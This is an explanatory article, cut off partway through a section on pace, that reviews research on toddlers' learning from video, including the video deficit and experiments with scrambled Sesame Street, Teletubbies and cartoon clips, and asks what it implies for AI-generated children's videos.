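# What research on young children and media shows about AI-generated video

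## Generated videos and how young children's learning from video is tested

Generated video is video whose pictures, voices or script come wholly or largely from generative AI, which is software that produces new images, sound or text on request. With these tools, one person can now make children's videos at home and post several a day. Many of these videos reach children under six through YouTube and similar services, and paediatricians, journalists and campaigners have said that they damage development. Hardly any research has tested this claim directly. Most of the relevant studies are older and cover television, videos for babies and video chat, so applying them to generated video requires knowing what they measured.

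"AI slop" is the popular name for cheap, mass-produced generated content that its makers put out to collect views. The term combines a video's origin, its coherence and its value to the viewer, which can vary independently. A generated video may be coherent, since a person can write a sensible script and use software only for the visuals. Some generated clips are also seamless enough to escape casual detection, as the New York Times journalist Lajka found in *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*. Incoherent video, whose events, objects or speech do not fit together, is older than generative AI. In *Effects of screen exposure on young children’s cognitive development*, Guellai, Somogyi and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which psychologists played every utterance in the children's programme *Teletubbies* backwards over the same pictures. A human-made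 video can also be coherent and still be of little use. Fitzpatrick, Binet and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies*, found no scientific studies that support the educational benefits of programmes such as *Baby Einstein*, a series of videos for infants.

"Quality" is the least precise of these words. In one study of bilingual toddlers cited by Guellai and colleagues, poor quality meant television for adults, television in the background, viewing alone and starting to watch at an early age, so the term described the circumstances of viewing more than the programmes. When applied to a video itself, low quality can only mean that a child of a given age finds little in it to follow or learn. By that definition, using software to make a video does not in itself affect a child, but it can matter by changing what appears on the screen and how many videos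 there are, since cheap production can fill a feed faster than a studio could.

### Two example clips

The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children, and two examples in Lajka's article make useful test cases. The first is a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" in which an animated horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg four seconds in. The second is a type of clip in which animals dive into swimming pools. These clips were a TikTok trend in the summer of 2025, and Lajka found some on YouTube Kids as well. Lajka describes letters beside a similar clip, in which a pink elephant and an orange flamingo do gymnastics on tightropes. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, treated the diving clips as alphabet lessons too when she said they would not help children learn about swimming, giraffes or "G".

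The horse is a cartoon with a wrong body and an impossible birth, while in the diving clips, as Barr pointed out, the animal and the pool could each be real and the problem is the combination. Otherwise they are the same kind of video. Some of the videos in the review showed warped faces or extra body parts, many contained garbled text, most had no coherent story, and none ran longer than about 30 seconds. In one, animals form out of paint squirted into a glass of water and then grow mermaid tails. All of the videos play the same way whatever the child says or does.

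Several of these features are older than generated video. A hand-drawn cartoon could also show a horse hatching from an egg, and ordinary television programmes don't respond to their viewers either. Unintended limbs and garbled writing come closer to being unique to generated video. The evidence differs a good deal between features, so a claim of harm has to name the feature that causes it.

### Kinds of evidence

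In a randomised experiment, researchers assign children to groups by chance, show each group something different and give all of them the same test. Random assignment spreads differences such as temperament or how much parents talk to their children across the groups, so a gap between the groups' scores most likely comes from what the children watched. Experiments with toddlers are usually small, often with a dozen children to a group, and the viewing lasts minutes.

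A correlational study records how much children watch and how they are doing, without changing what families do. One that Guellai and colleagues review compared children with and without a language delay. Children who watched two hours of television a day between 15 and 48 months were four times as likely to have a delay, and six times as likely if they had started watching before 12 months. The viewing may not have caused the delays, however. Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out that parents may turn to screens more often with a difficult child, and that children from poorer families spend more time on screens.

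Results also depend on how the data are analysed. In a survey of parents, each daily hour of baby videos at 8 to 16 months was associated with a lower vocabulary score. According to Guellai and colleagues, other researchers reanalysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions with different statistical methods. Under one method, infants who watched no screens were behind those who watched some.

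A cohort study follows the same children over years. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe one of 1,800 Canadian children. When the children were 4, their parents reported how much violent content they saw, and teachers reported on the children's behaviour and schoolwork at 8 and 13. Early exposure was associated with poorer attention, more emotional distress and more antisocial behaviour later, even after the researchers allowed for the child's earlier aggression, hostile parenting and family income. Because the viewing came first, the later problems are less likely to have caused it, but something the researchers didn't measure could have caused both.

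To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group, so a *d* of 0.5 means that the groups' averages are half that spread apart. Sparks (2020), in *How Can Video Lessons Affect Learning for the Youngest Students*, expresses this in percentiles. If the average child in the weaker group is at the 50th percentile, the average child in the stronger group is at about the 69th.

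A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, so its result depends on which study designs it includes. The education website EdCentral summarises one that drew on 63 studies of young children's learning from media, most of them on English vocabulary. The experiments showed a positive effect of 0.30, while the correlational studies found an association of 0.07, which is close to zero. This is probably because an experimenter picks a suitable video and makes sure the child sees it, whereas a survey covers whatever happens to be on at home.

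With infants who cannot yet talk, researchers often record looking time, the seconds a child spends looking at the screen or the share of the video the child watches. Looking time is easy to misread because a long look may come from interest, surprise or puzzlement, none of which is the same as learning.

The timing of a test also limits what it can show. A test straight after viewing measures a temporary state. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite an experiment in which unrealistic content weakened young children's executive function (the skills of holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between rules) in the short term. That result doesn't show whether the children were any different a week later. A test the next day measures memory, and only a follow-up over months or years can show much about development.

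### The video deficit: copying and searching

The main finding about the youngest viewers is that they learn less from a video than from the same demonstration in person. Researchers call this the video deficit, or sometimes the transfer deficit, because the difficulty often appears when a child has to apply what they saw on a screen to the real world.

Barr, Muentener and Garcia (2007), in *Age-related changes in deferred imitation from television by 6- to 18-month-olds*, studied deferred imitation with a hand puppet that wore a mitten. They visited 108 infants aged 12, 15 or 18 months at home and randomly assigned them to three groups. For the live group, an experimenter knelt in front of the infant with the puppet out of reach, took off the mitten, shook it to ring a bell inside and put it back on. She did this three times in about half a minute. The video group watched a film of the same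 actions on the family's own television, but saw them six times so that the researchers could test whether repetition would offset any disadvantage of learning from a screen. A baseline group saw no demonstration, which showed how often infants pull off the mitten without one. The live and video groups were tested a day later. An experimenter handed over the puppet, now without its bell, and an observer counted how many of the three actions the infant performed within 90 seconds.

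Both groups watched closely, the video group for 90% of the time and the live group for 94%, a difference that could be due to chance. Despite this similar attention, the video group learned less than the live group at some ages. At 12 months the two groups did equally well. At 15 months the infants who had watched a person copied her, while those who had watched the film did no better than the baseline group. At 18 months infants learned something from the film, though less than from the person.

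In a second experiment, 15-month-olds who watched the film twelve times in one sitting still did not outperform the baseline group, but those who watched it six times on each of two days did. The video groups did not differ reliably from one another, so the results only suggest that spreading out the repetitions helps. In a third experiment, 6-month-olds copied the film and the person equally well.

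The live demonstration in the puppet study was about as long as a generated clip, so a 30-second running time does not rule out learning, at least from a person. Children may need longer to learn from video. In Strouse and Troseth's *Don’t try this at home*, shortening a demonstration changed 24-month-olds' copying in the video group but not in the live group. The same study shows that the video deficit does not always appear. With the original, longer demonstration, children copied a video on a laboratory monitor as well as they copied a person in the room. They copied less only when the video played on the family television, where they had a history of watching.

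Hermesch, Seehagen and colleagues (2025) report more recent figures in *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants*. They used two toys that a child puts together in three steps, a rattle and a wooden rabbit, and again waited 24 hours before testing. On average, 15-month-olds reproduced about 1.4 of the three steps after a live demonstration and 0.7 after a video. At 24 months the averages were about 2.75 and 2.0. Among 15-month-olds who napped and whose carer stayed silent, the live group averaged 1.88 steps and the video group 0.88, with standard deviations of about 0.9, so the one-step gap is an effect size (*d*) of roughly 1.1. Other 15-month-olds copied the same video when tested immediately, which suggests that infants of this age took in the actions but could not recall them a day later. The live and video groups belonged to separate experiments, the live one run on home visits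 and the video one through video chat during the pandemic, so part of the gap may come from the setting.

The hidden-toy task tests whether a child can act on information from a screen. The child gets to know a room, then watches on a monitor next door while an experimenter hides a toy in that room, and finally returns to look for it. Troseth and DeLoache, in *The medium can obscure the message* (1998), found that children of 2½ were very good at this and that 2-year-olds were not. According to Vanderbilt University's *Toddlers have difficulty understanding relationship between video and reality* (2003), 2-year-olds who watched through a window the size of a television always found the toy, so the failure does not come from poor memory or lack of interest in the game. In a later version reported in Lovato and Waxman's *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* (2016), the success rate was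 77% when the child had been in the room for the hiding and 27% after closed-circuit video.

In another condition, Troseth and DeLoache placed the monitor behind the window so that some 2-year-olds believed they were watching the room directly. These children did substantially better than those who knew they were watching television, although both groups saw much the same picture.

### How large the deficit is

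Single experiments with a dozen children per group give imprecise results that vary widely, so *Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) pooled 122 effect sizes from 59 reports on children up to age 6. The public dataset behind the analysis, LangCog's *Video deficit*, includes 3,004 participants. In the table, a minus sign means that the video group did worse than the group with a live teacher, and the confidence interval is the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

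| Comparisons pooled by Strouse and Samson | Average effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.53 | −0.66 to −0.41 |
| Children under 36 months | −0.63 | −0.77 to −0.50 |
| Children of 36 months and over | −0.25 | −0.50 to −0.01 |
| Copying actions | −0.58 | −0.76 to −0.41 |
| Finding hidden objects | −1.00 | −1.40 to −0.60 |
| Learning language | −0.27 | −0.41 to −0.14 |
| Recorded video | −0.49 | −0.62 to −0.36 |
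| Live video | −0.82 | −1.17 to −0.48 |

The video deficit shrinks by more than half after children turn three. Among children under three, the average child with a live teacher scores at about the 74th percentile of the video group, compared with about the 60th among older children. The size of the deficit also depends on the task, and the hidden-toy studies stand out from the rest.

Strouse and Samson found no reliable difference between live and recorded video, though one would expect a live link to help. The mix of live studies explains much of the pattern in the last row. Ten of the fifteen live comparisons used a one-way feed, in which the person on the screen could not see the child, and eight of those ten were hidden-object tasks, where the deficit is largest.

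The overall figure may be too high. Strouse and Samson warn of weaknesses in some studies and of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings more often than null results. Children have also changed. Russo (2017), in *Young Children’s Representational Understanding*, found that 24-month-olds used spoken information from live video as well as they used information from a person in the room, which toddlers a decade earlier had not done. Some other recent experiments have found a weak deficit or none. Hermesch and colleagues still found a clear one between 2021 and 2023, though their study had the design problem already described. The deficit seems to be real for children under three, moderate on average, and perhaps smaller now than at the time of the classic studies.

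### Why it happens

One explanation is perceptual. A flat picture offers fewer cues than a solid object, so an infant stores a less detailed memory of it, which then matches the real object poorly. Barr and colleagues cite recordings of brain activity in which 18-month-olds took noticeably longer to tell a familiar toy from a new one in photographs than with the real toys. This explanation also fits the finding that repetition helps. But it implies that the youngest infants should show the largest deficit, and the 6-month-olds in the puppet study showed none. Schmidt, Crawley-Davis and Anderson (2007) found further evidence against a purely perceptual explanation. They simplified the hidden-toy task by making the search space flat, like the screen, and in another experiment by having the person on video tell the child where the toy was. Two-year-olds still did poorly. Their first searches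 were better than chance, but afterwards they tended to search earlier hiding places again.

A second explanation, developed by DeLoache, is that young children have trouble understanding a picture as both an object in its own right and a symbol of something else. At 9 months, infants grab at toys on a screen, but by 19 months they have learned that they can't hold these toys, and they point at them instead. On this view, children between about 1 and 2½ know that the toy on the screen is not real but don't yet understand that they can learn about a real toy from it. The deficit should then grow from the first year into the second, as it did in the puppet study. The window trick is also strong evidence for this view, because what the children believed about the screen affected how well they did.

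Toddlers may be less confused than this suggests. In *For 19-Month-Olds, What Happens On-Screen Stays On-Screen*, Revencu and Csibra (2021) let infants watch a ball roll off a seesaw into one of two boxes. With a real ball, those who chose a box picked the right one 83% of the time. The researchers then showed a cartoon seesaw on a television with the real boxes just beneath the screen. Only half of the infants chose any box, and as a group they did not expect the cartoon ball to be in the real boxes. When the boxes were also part of the cartoon, the infants could follow the ball. Children this age seem to keep what happens in a cartoon separate from the room around them. That makes sense for most animation, but it would keep them from finding the toy in the hidden-toy task.

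The remaining explanation is that infants learn readily from social partners who react to them, which a recording does not do. In an experiment that Lovato and Waxman describe, 2-year-olds who had first played with the experimenter over a two-way video link found the toy 65% of the time, compared with 35% for children who had watched a recording of her playing with someone else. Support for this explanation is uneven. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues found that a responsive person on the screen was not enough to support toddlers' word learning. In the study by Hermesch and colleagues, 15-month-olds remembered fewer actions when the carer beside them read out scripted remarks such as "Look, she has made something!"

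The apparent benefit of responsive video may come partly from a sense that the scene is happening here and now. In *Mirror, Peephole and Video* (2020), Lenninger, Persson and colleagues hid an object under one of two cups. Two-year-olds chose the correct cup more often after watching through an opening or on live video than after watching a recording or a mirror, although nobody in the live video reacted to what the child did.

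Strouse and Samson conclude that several mechanisms probably work together, which seems right. The perceptual account explains the effect of repetition, and the account about pictures explains the age pattern and the result of the window trick, but neither explains why a conversation beforehand helps a child find a toy.

### What this means for generated clips

The videos in the imitation experiments were about as easy to follow as video can be. The film in the puppet study repeated the same three simple actions in close-up and showed nothing impossible, yet 15-month-olds learned less from it than from a person. Toddlers therefore very likely learn little from a generated clip of a diving giraffe, but the same is true of a great deal of careful human-made television. To find out whether generated video has a distinct effect, researchers would have to compare a generated clip with a human-made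 one of the same length on the same subject, or an incoherent generated clip with a coherent one, and test children of the same age on the same task.

A video that teaches a child little is not necessarily harmful. Strouse told Sparks that people sometimes misread the research as proof that young children cannot learn from video, when they only learn less efficiently and may need more repetition or an adult beside them. A toddler who learns nothing from the clip of the horse and the egg has lost half a minute. The clip would do harm only if it had a lasting effect, such as a false belief or weaker attention, or took up time the child would have spent on something better.

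## Whether a video's order and sense matter to young children

People often complain that AI-generated videos for children make no sense. Whether this matters to a child depends first on whether the child notices, and that changes a great deal between ages one and five. Since about 1980, psychologists have studied this by making good children's television incomprehensible and recording how children respond.

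### What "incoherent" can mean

Narrative coherence is the degree to which cause, goal and time connect a video's events into one story. People often confuse it with four narrower properties:

- Order of shots. A shot is a continuous stretch of video between two cuts. In *Teletubbies*, a character jumps into a hole in the roof of a burrow, and after a cut we see the character slide down a ramp into the kitchen. If the second shot comes first, the journey disappears, although each shot still looks normal.
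- Intelligible speech. The child can make out the words and knows most of them.
- Constancy of objects within a shot. A horse that has four legs at the start of the shot has four legs at the end.
- Causal links between events. One thing makes the next happen, as when a crab's claw pierces a ball and the ball goes flat. A string of such accidents to unrelated characters still isn't a story.

A video can have some of these properties and lack the others. In the clips of diving animals, the animal jumps and lands in the water, so the clips have hardly any order to get wrong, but they have no story either. Human-made videos for babies often have no story. According to *Video Comprehensibility and Attention in Very Young Children* (Pempek, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2010), most *Baby Einstein* videos are unconnected shots over music, so reordering the shots would make them no harder to follow.

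Comprehensibility, or how well a viewer of a given age can follow a video, is a separate matter. A story that seems simple to an adult may be beyond a one-year-old, to whom the coherent and scrambled versions may seem much the same.

### *Sesame Street* out of order and in Greek

In *The effects of TV program comprehensibility on preschool children's visual attention*, Anderson, Lorch and colleagues (1981) made parts of *Sesame Street*, an American programme for preschoolers, hard to follow. They put the shots in random order, played each spoken line backwards, or replaced the English dialogue with Greek, but left the sound effects and camera changes as they were. If cuts, movement and noise were all that kept children watching, the altered parts should have held their attention as well as the normal ones.

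*Determining if two-year-olds prefer comprehensible television* (Frankenfield, 2004) describes how children aged 2, 3½ and 5 watched television while free to move about and play with toys. At every age they looked less at the parts that had been made harder to understand, though the difference was slightly smaller for the youngest. Speech that was backwards or in Greek clearly reduced their attention, while putting the shots in random order reduced it only a little. Random order may have had less effect because each short shot still made sense by itself and young children are not yet good at joining shots together.

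Total looking also rose with age, from about a third of the time among 2-year-olds to nearly half among 3½-year-olds and almost two thirds among 5-year-olds. This fits the idea that children watch more as they understand more. Frankenfield also describes an analysis in which 3- and 5-year-olds looked more at *Sesame Street* when the dialogue referred to something they could see or hear at that moment.

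Children can look at a programme without thinking much about it, so *Preschool children's attention to television* (Lorch and Castle, 1997) used a second task to measure how absorbed they were. While 35 five-year-olds watched 35 minutes of *Sesame Street*, they had to respond as fast as they could to a sound that came on at intervals. Children respond more slowly when their minds are busy with the programme. When they were looking at the screen, they responded more slowly if the speech made sense than if it didn't, so incomprehensible speech absorbed them less even while they watched. In the normal segments, responses also slowed the longer a look lasted, as the children became more absorbed. This did not happen in the segments with reordered scenes or incomprehensible speech.

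### The age at which order starts to matter

To find out how early this sensitivity begins, Pempek and colleagues showed 103 infants aged 6, 12, 18 or 24 months a ten-minute segment of *Teletubbies* in its normal form and in a distorted one. The distorted version had its shots in random order for about half of the infants and backwards speech for the rest. Each infant sat on a parent's lap at a table with a few toys, and the researchers timed every look at the screen.

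Infants paid less attention in the second ten minutes whichever version came last, so the main analysis covers only the first ten. It therefore compares separate groups of 11 to 15 infants. The two kinds of distortion gave nearly the same results, and the table combines them.

| Age | Share of time looking, normal | Share of time looking, distorted | Average look, normal | Average look, distorted |
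|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58% | 56% | 9.2 s | 8.9 s |
| 12 months | 48% | 50% | 8.2 s | 8.0 s |
| 18 months | 64% | 65% | 14.6 s | 8.4 s |
| 24 months | 79% | 64% | 23.1 s | 9.5 s |

At 6 and 12 months, the distortions made no difference. At 18 and 24 months, children's average look at the normal version was much longer than their average look at the distorted ones (*d* = 0.93 and 1.04, respectively). The evidence is firmer for the 24-month-olds, who also had reliably more of the very long looks that show deep engagement.

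The distortions shortened looks but did not reliably reduce total looking at any age. The 18-month-olds watched the distorted version for just as long overall, in more and shorter looks. The 15-point gap at 24 months is large, but with so few children the analysis did not show a reliable effect. Heart rate, which slows when a person concentrates, slowed more during long looks, but no more for the normal version than for the distorted one. Pempek and colleagues suggest that sitting on a lap in front of a television raised all the children's attention close to its maximum, while the children in the *Sesame Street* experiment could wander off.

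Surprisingly, 12-month-olds ignored backwards speech, even though many infants understand more than 50 words by 11 months. Most of the talk in *Teletubbies* comes from a narrator whom the child never sees, and Pempek and colleagues think the younger infants may not have connected this voice with the action. Following a sequence of shots is also demanding, because the child has to remember the last shot while working out the next. In adults, 17 areas of the brain's outer layer are active when film scenes play in the right order but not during random sequences, and many of these areas mature slowly.

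In an earlier experiment, Richards and Cronise also found the change at about 18 months, but their comparison was weaker. They showed infants a *Sesame Street* film and computer-generated shapes with random sounds, and only those aged 18 months or older looked longer at the film. Frankenfield points out that the older infants may simply have preferred puppets to shapes. The *Teletubbies* experiment avoids this problem because both versions had the same characters.

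### Memory for a crab and a snowman

Looking times can't show whether a child retains anything from a video. *Meaningful Memory?* (Sonne, Kingo and Krøjgaard, 2018), a study from Aarhus University in Denmark, tested what 18-month-olds remembered of a cartoon two weeks later. It is also a useful check because it is independent of the American group around the psychologist Daniel Anderson, who contributed to most of the other experiments on comprehensibility.

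The researchers made two silent 30-second cartoons, about as long as the longest generated clips in the *New York Times* review. In one, a crab comes onto a beach and plays with a ball until a claw punctures it, then leaves. In the other, a snowman jumps up and down and makes a hat bounce until it lands on his head. Each infant watched one cartoon four times in a row. Two weeks later, the infants saw that cartoon next to the other one while an eye-tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking, measured how long they looked at each. Infants who didn't remember the first visit should look at both for about the same time.

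There were three versions:

- 38 infants saw the cartoon as made. At the test they spent 65% of their looking time on the familiar cartoon, clear evidence that they remembered it.
- 33 infants saw a version with 98% of the pixels removed, so that colours and movement remained but nobody could tell what was happening. They spent 44% of their time on the familiar cartoon, which could be chance.
- 36 infants saw the cartoon cut into one-second pieces and put back together out of order, so that the crab, ball and beach stayed visible but the events no longer followed. They spent 54% of their time on the familiar cartoon, which could also be chance.

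The comparison with the scrambled version is more informative because it shows that recognisable characters and objects were not enough for a clear memory. The difference between the normal and scrambled groups works out to a *d* of just over 0.5.

The infants watched the scrambled cartoon for about as long as the normal one, both during the first visit and at the test. This agrees with the *Teletubbies* figures for total looking time at 18 months. But scrambling seems to have kept the infants from remembering what they saw.

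Sonne and colleagues tested the scrambled cartoon in a separate, later study, so infants weren't randomly assigned to the normal or scrambled version. The scrambled cartoon jumped every second, and the researchers can't rule out that the jumps themselves interfered with memory. Equal looking time is also weak evidence of forgetting, since infants sometimes remember something and show no preference. The researchers define a storyline loosely, as a simple sequence of actions by a character, with a beginning and an end. They don't know whether the order of events or the character's purpose did more to make the normal version memorable.

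They also describe an earlier experiment in which they covered parts of a 30-second cartoon for three seconds in total. Infants remembered the cartoon less well when the covered moments fell at the boundary between one event and the next. Toddlers seem to rely on those boundaries, which a clip might lack if one event runs into another without a clear change.

If these results carry over to generated video, a toddler is more likely to forget a nonsensical clip than to remember it in detail. However, the test measured whether children recognized a cartoon, not whether they believed what happened in it.

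### Following a cut

Eye-tracking helps to explain why disorder in a video affects children so much less than it affects adults. Infants can follow much of what happens within a single shot, but they have difficulty when the video cuts to another. In Zero to Three's *Media and Technology in the Lives of Infants and Toddlers* (2013), Anderson and Hanson describe 6-month-olds who looked at the video of the right parent on hearing "mama" or "papa", and 10-month-olds who recognised familiar purposeful actions in shots of several seconds.

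For *Effect of sequential video shot comprehensibility on attentional synchrony* (2018), Kirkorian and Anderson recorded the eye movements of 30 four-year-olds and 32 adults during 19 minutes of *Sesame Street*. Half of each age group saw the shots in their proper order, and the other half saw the shots within each story in random order. For every frame, the researchers drew an ellipse around where the viewers in a group were looking. A small ellipse means everyone was looking at the same thing, which suggests they understood the scene in the same way.

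The four-year-olds' ellipses were about twice the size of the adults'. Random order enlarged the adults' ellipses by about a quarter and left the children's almost unchanged. With the shots in order, the adults' gaze drew closer together from shot to shot as a story went on. The children's gaze did too, at roughly a third of the adults' rate, so the story was giving them some help. Neither group's gaze drew closer together when the shots were in random order.

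One weakness of the recordings is that the eye-tracker got usable data for just under half of the possible moments with the children, compared with more than four fifths with the adults. Similar eye movements also don't prove that the children failed to notice the disorder, since four-year-olds understand a fair amount of *Sesame Street* when asked about it. They may notice that a story is muddled without yet using the story to predict where to look.

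In other experiments, children's skill with cuts appeared to develop with age. When an animated object leaves one side of the screen, adults look straight to the other side, where by film convention it will reappear, while four-year-olds look there only once it has reappeared. In an earlier, related experiment, four-year-olds and adults tended to look to the centre of the screen after a cut. One-year-olds did not, and they seemed to need several seconds to orient themselves in the new scene. The average shot in the *Sesame Street* material lasted six seconds, so an infant might spend much of each shot doing this.

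By age three, children can use dolls to re-enact a short film with simple cuts, pans and zooms. According to Frankenfield, the same researchers then made films that required viewers to infer, for example, that two actions were happening at the same time. On average, 62% of four-year-olds and 88% of seven-year-olds clearly understood them. Many preschoolers will therefore not understand a video that depends on such inferences, even if it makes sense to an adult.

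### A story and a lesson at the same time

Many generated clips carry a lesson, such as a letter of the alphabet next to an animal. The main theory of how children learn from such material is the capacity model of the media researcher Shalom Fisch. It starts from the limits of working memory: people can hold and use only a little information at a time, and young children even less. Aladé and Nathanson (2016) describe the model in *What Preschoolers Bring to the Show*.

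A child watching an educational programme uses the same working memory to process the story and the lesson. Fisch argues that children mostly watch for entertainment, so they give the story priority and use whatever capacity is left for the lesson. He calls this narrative dominance. A story that is complicated or requires a lot of inference therefore leaves less working memory for the lesson.

How much the story and the lesson compete depends on what Fisch calls distance, or how separate they are. If a character has to count the planks to build a bridge, a child who follows the story is already doing the counting. But if the story stops while a number floats past, the child has to process the number in addition to the story. Children can also choose to put more effort into the lesson, for instance because the subject interests them.

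The model assumes a story, so its implications for a clip without one are open to interpretation. One reading is that nothing competes with the lesson, so the child has more capacity for it. *Sesame Street* has used short segments about a single letter. Another reading is that children look for a story anyway and spend their effort working out why an elephant is on a tightrope. A letter next to the elephant is unconnected to the action, so in Fisch's terms the distance is large and the child will probably attend to the elephant.

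The first reading seems more plausible for plain clips and the second for clips in which something eye-catching happens, but neither has been tested directly. Aladé and Nathanson showed 78 children between 3 and 5½ the same short educational programme and found general support for the idea that knowledge, interest, verbal ability and memory are linked to how well children understand it. Because every child saw the same programme, the study can't show what happens when the story is missing.

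In this model, children's existing knowledge also reduces the work of processing a video. Preschoolers learn more easily from a programme whose characters and setting they know. A child who can sing "Old MacDonald" may follow a confusing video of it with little trouble, because the song supplies a structure that the pictures lack.

### Whether nonsense can hold a child's attention

The results of these experiments don't fit well with the idea that nonsense keeps young children watching. Preschoolers looked less at incomprehensible television, and toddlers of 18 and 24 months looked away from it sooner. No age group looked reliably longer at a shuffled or garbled programme than at the original in any of the experiments.

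One counterargument is that children can watch a video without understanding it. Brightness, movement and novelty may be enough, especially for infants. Decent evidence supports part of this. The 6- and 12-month-olds in the *Teletubbies* experiment watched both versions for about half the time, and since order and speech made no difference to them, something else must have kept them looking. *Visual motherese?* (Wass and Smith, 2014) summarises experiments on salience, which is how strongly part of a picture stands out through brightness, colour or movement. At 3 months, salience is a better predictor than faces of where infants look. Its relative influence has declined by 9 months, and declines further by adulthood.

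Children also start looking at a screen for different reasons than they keep looking. In *Attentional Inertia in Children's Extended Looking at Television*, a review of how children watch television, Richards and Anderson (2004) explain that sounds, movement and visual change draw a child's eyes to the screen. The child then quickly judges whether the programme is worth watching, using features that usually go with children's content, such as animation, puppets and odd voices. After that, it matters whether the child understands the programme. An animated clip with animals and a nursery song has these features from the start, so a toddler will probably watch at least long enough to find out whether it makes sense.

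There are limits to how well colour and movement alone hold young children's attention. When Sonne and colleagues removed most of the pixels from their cartoons but kept the colours and motion, 18-month-olds looked at the screen for 21 of the 60 seconds, against 46 seconds for those shown the normal cartoons. They wanted something they could recognise. Infants can't follow most adult television, and although it has plenty of cuts and noise, those who play with it on in the background only glance at it, about 46 times an hour and seldom for more than a few seconds.

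Novelty is also a weak explanation. Preschoolers kept looking at an episode of *Blue's Clues*, a programme for their age, when they watched it five days in a row. Only the five-year-old boys lost a little interest. Infants of 12 to 15 months looked more at baby videos after 30 or more repetitions.

Salience doesn't easily override meaning in older viewers either. In *Semantic content outweighs low-level saliency in determining children's and adults' fixation*, researchers tracked the eyes of children and adults during film and cartoon clips. The position of faces predicted where they looked at least as well as brightness and movement did, and clearly better for one of the clips.

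Wass and Smith analysed five minutes from each of seven programmes for toddlers and seven for adults, frame by frame. The toddler programmes had stronger colours but did not flicker more overall. Unlike the adult programmes, they tended to have movement and the visually busy part of the picture near the face of the character who was speaking. Human producers apparently use what catches a toddler's eye to direct attention to what matters. None of these studies checked whether generated clips do the same. If the most striking thing on the screen is an error, such as an extra leg, it will draw attention to something that carries no information.

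The best remaining argument that nonsense attracts young children is that it surprises them, but the infant research on surprise is mixed. After 10- and 11-month-olds had got used to a video of an everyday action, they looked longer if it paused in the middle of the action than if it paused at the end. That suggests a break in sense can catch an infant's attention. Yet in an experiment by Friedman that Frankenfield describes, 8-month-olds looked longer at falling objects and pouring liquid when the film ran forwards than when it ran backwards. Infants notice when events go wrong, but this does not reliably make them watch longer.

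The laboratory results are harder to apply to generated clips because the clips are so short. The children in the *Teletubbies* experiment had ten minutes to lose interest. At 24 months, they still looked at the distorted version 64% of the time, in looks of almost ten seconds. At that rate, a toddler would watch about 19 seconds of a 30-second clip that made no sense before the next clip began. Pempek and colleagues suspect that toddlers who have lost interest in a programme would start paying attention again if its characters and settings changed, and in a feed of short videos, those change every half minute.

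Attention to one clip may also carry over to the next. The longer a child has been looking at the television, the less likely the child is to look away, which Richards and Anderson call attentional inertia. In 3- and 5-year-olds, a look had a 57% chance of ending in its first three seconds. If it lasted longer, it had a 34% chance of ending in the next three seconds, and if it lasted beyond those, a 24% chance of ending in the three after that. The effect held even when *Sesame Street* moved to an unrelated segment. Five-year-olds who had been looking for five seconds when the segment changed kept looking for about 18 more seconds, while those who had been looking for a minute kept looking for about 40 more.

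Those segments were about 90 seconds long and each made sense on its own, so the figures don't show that inertia would keep a child watching a series of incoherent clips. Lorch and Castle's results suggest it wouldn't, since children became gradually more absorbed only in segments they could follow. But if a feed mixes coherent and incoherent clips, as YouTube's may well do, inertia could keep a preschooler watching through some of the incoherent ones.

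This evidence suggests that short incoherent clips will get a toddler's attention, and that infants will watch them about as readily as anything else. It does not support the stronger claim that nonsense holds children's attention better than a story would, and some of it is evidence against that claim. High view counts don't settle the matter, because they record only that a video played, not how the child watched it or what else the child could have watched.

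### The horse and the egg

The laboratory distortions disrupted the order of the pictures or the accompanying words but left each picture intact. In the "Old MacDonald" clip, the fault is mainly in the picture, which shows a misshapen horse hatching from an egg. The egg still comes before the animal, and if the singing is clear, a child hears familiar words in a familiar order.

Backwards speech is a fair model for a generated clip with a slurred or meaningless voice, and the *Sesame Street* results suggest that such a voice would put off children aged two and over. Random shot order resembles a clip that jumps between unrelated scenes. The scrambled crab cartoon is similar, and its length makes it the best match for a generated clip. None of these experiments tested anything like garbled on-screen writing. It can hardly confuse a two-year-old who doesn't read, though it might matter to a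 child learning letters.

The horse's birth is a faulty causal link, but a viewer has to know that horses don't hatch from eggs to find it strange. An 18-month-old who doesn't know this may follow it as easily as a crab bursting a ball. The birth also meets the loose definition of a storyline that Sonne and colleagues use, since it has a character and an action with a beginning and an end. Older children know more about horses, but how an impossible event affects them is a separate question from whether they can follow it.

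None of these experiments changed the shape of an object while the child was looking at it. In the scrambled version the crab jumped about but stayed a crab, and the version without pixels removed it altogether. So they can't show what a toddler makes of a body that gains a limb in the middle of a shot, a face that warps, or an animal that forms out of paint and grows a mermaid's tail. Such changes might be worse than shuffled shots, because infants follow events within a shot long before they can connect one shot to another, so a fault within a shot would affect even children too young to notice that the shots are out of order. But toddlers see plenty of cartoon characters stretch and flatten, so these changes may not bother them.

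Researchers could test this with two versions of the crab cartoon that show the same actions in the same order. In one version the crab would keep its shape, and in the other its claws would multiply or the ball would turn into something else. They would assign infants of 12, 18 and 24 months to one version or the other, time how long they look, and test their memory two weeks later. A difference at 12 months, where shuffling had no effect, would mean that this fault of generated video affects children whom the older distortions did not.

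## Fast pace, impossible events and self-control after viewing

A child can follow a whole clip even when it shows impossible events. The best-known experiments on children's cartoons test whether a few minutes of a fast or fantastical programme leave preschoolers less able to concentrate, wait and follow rules.

Pace is how many times a minute shots, scenes or characters change, but researchers measure it in different ways. Some count camera cuts, others count complete changes of scene, and others use software that registers a new scene when enough of the picture changes. In *Television and Children's Executive Function*, Lillard, Li and Boguszewski (2015) describe a survey of 85 programmes that also counted movement, talking and music. On its scale, the action series *Mighty Morphin' Power Rangers* was nearly three times as fast as the gentle *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*.

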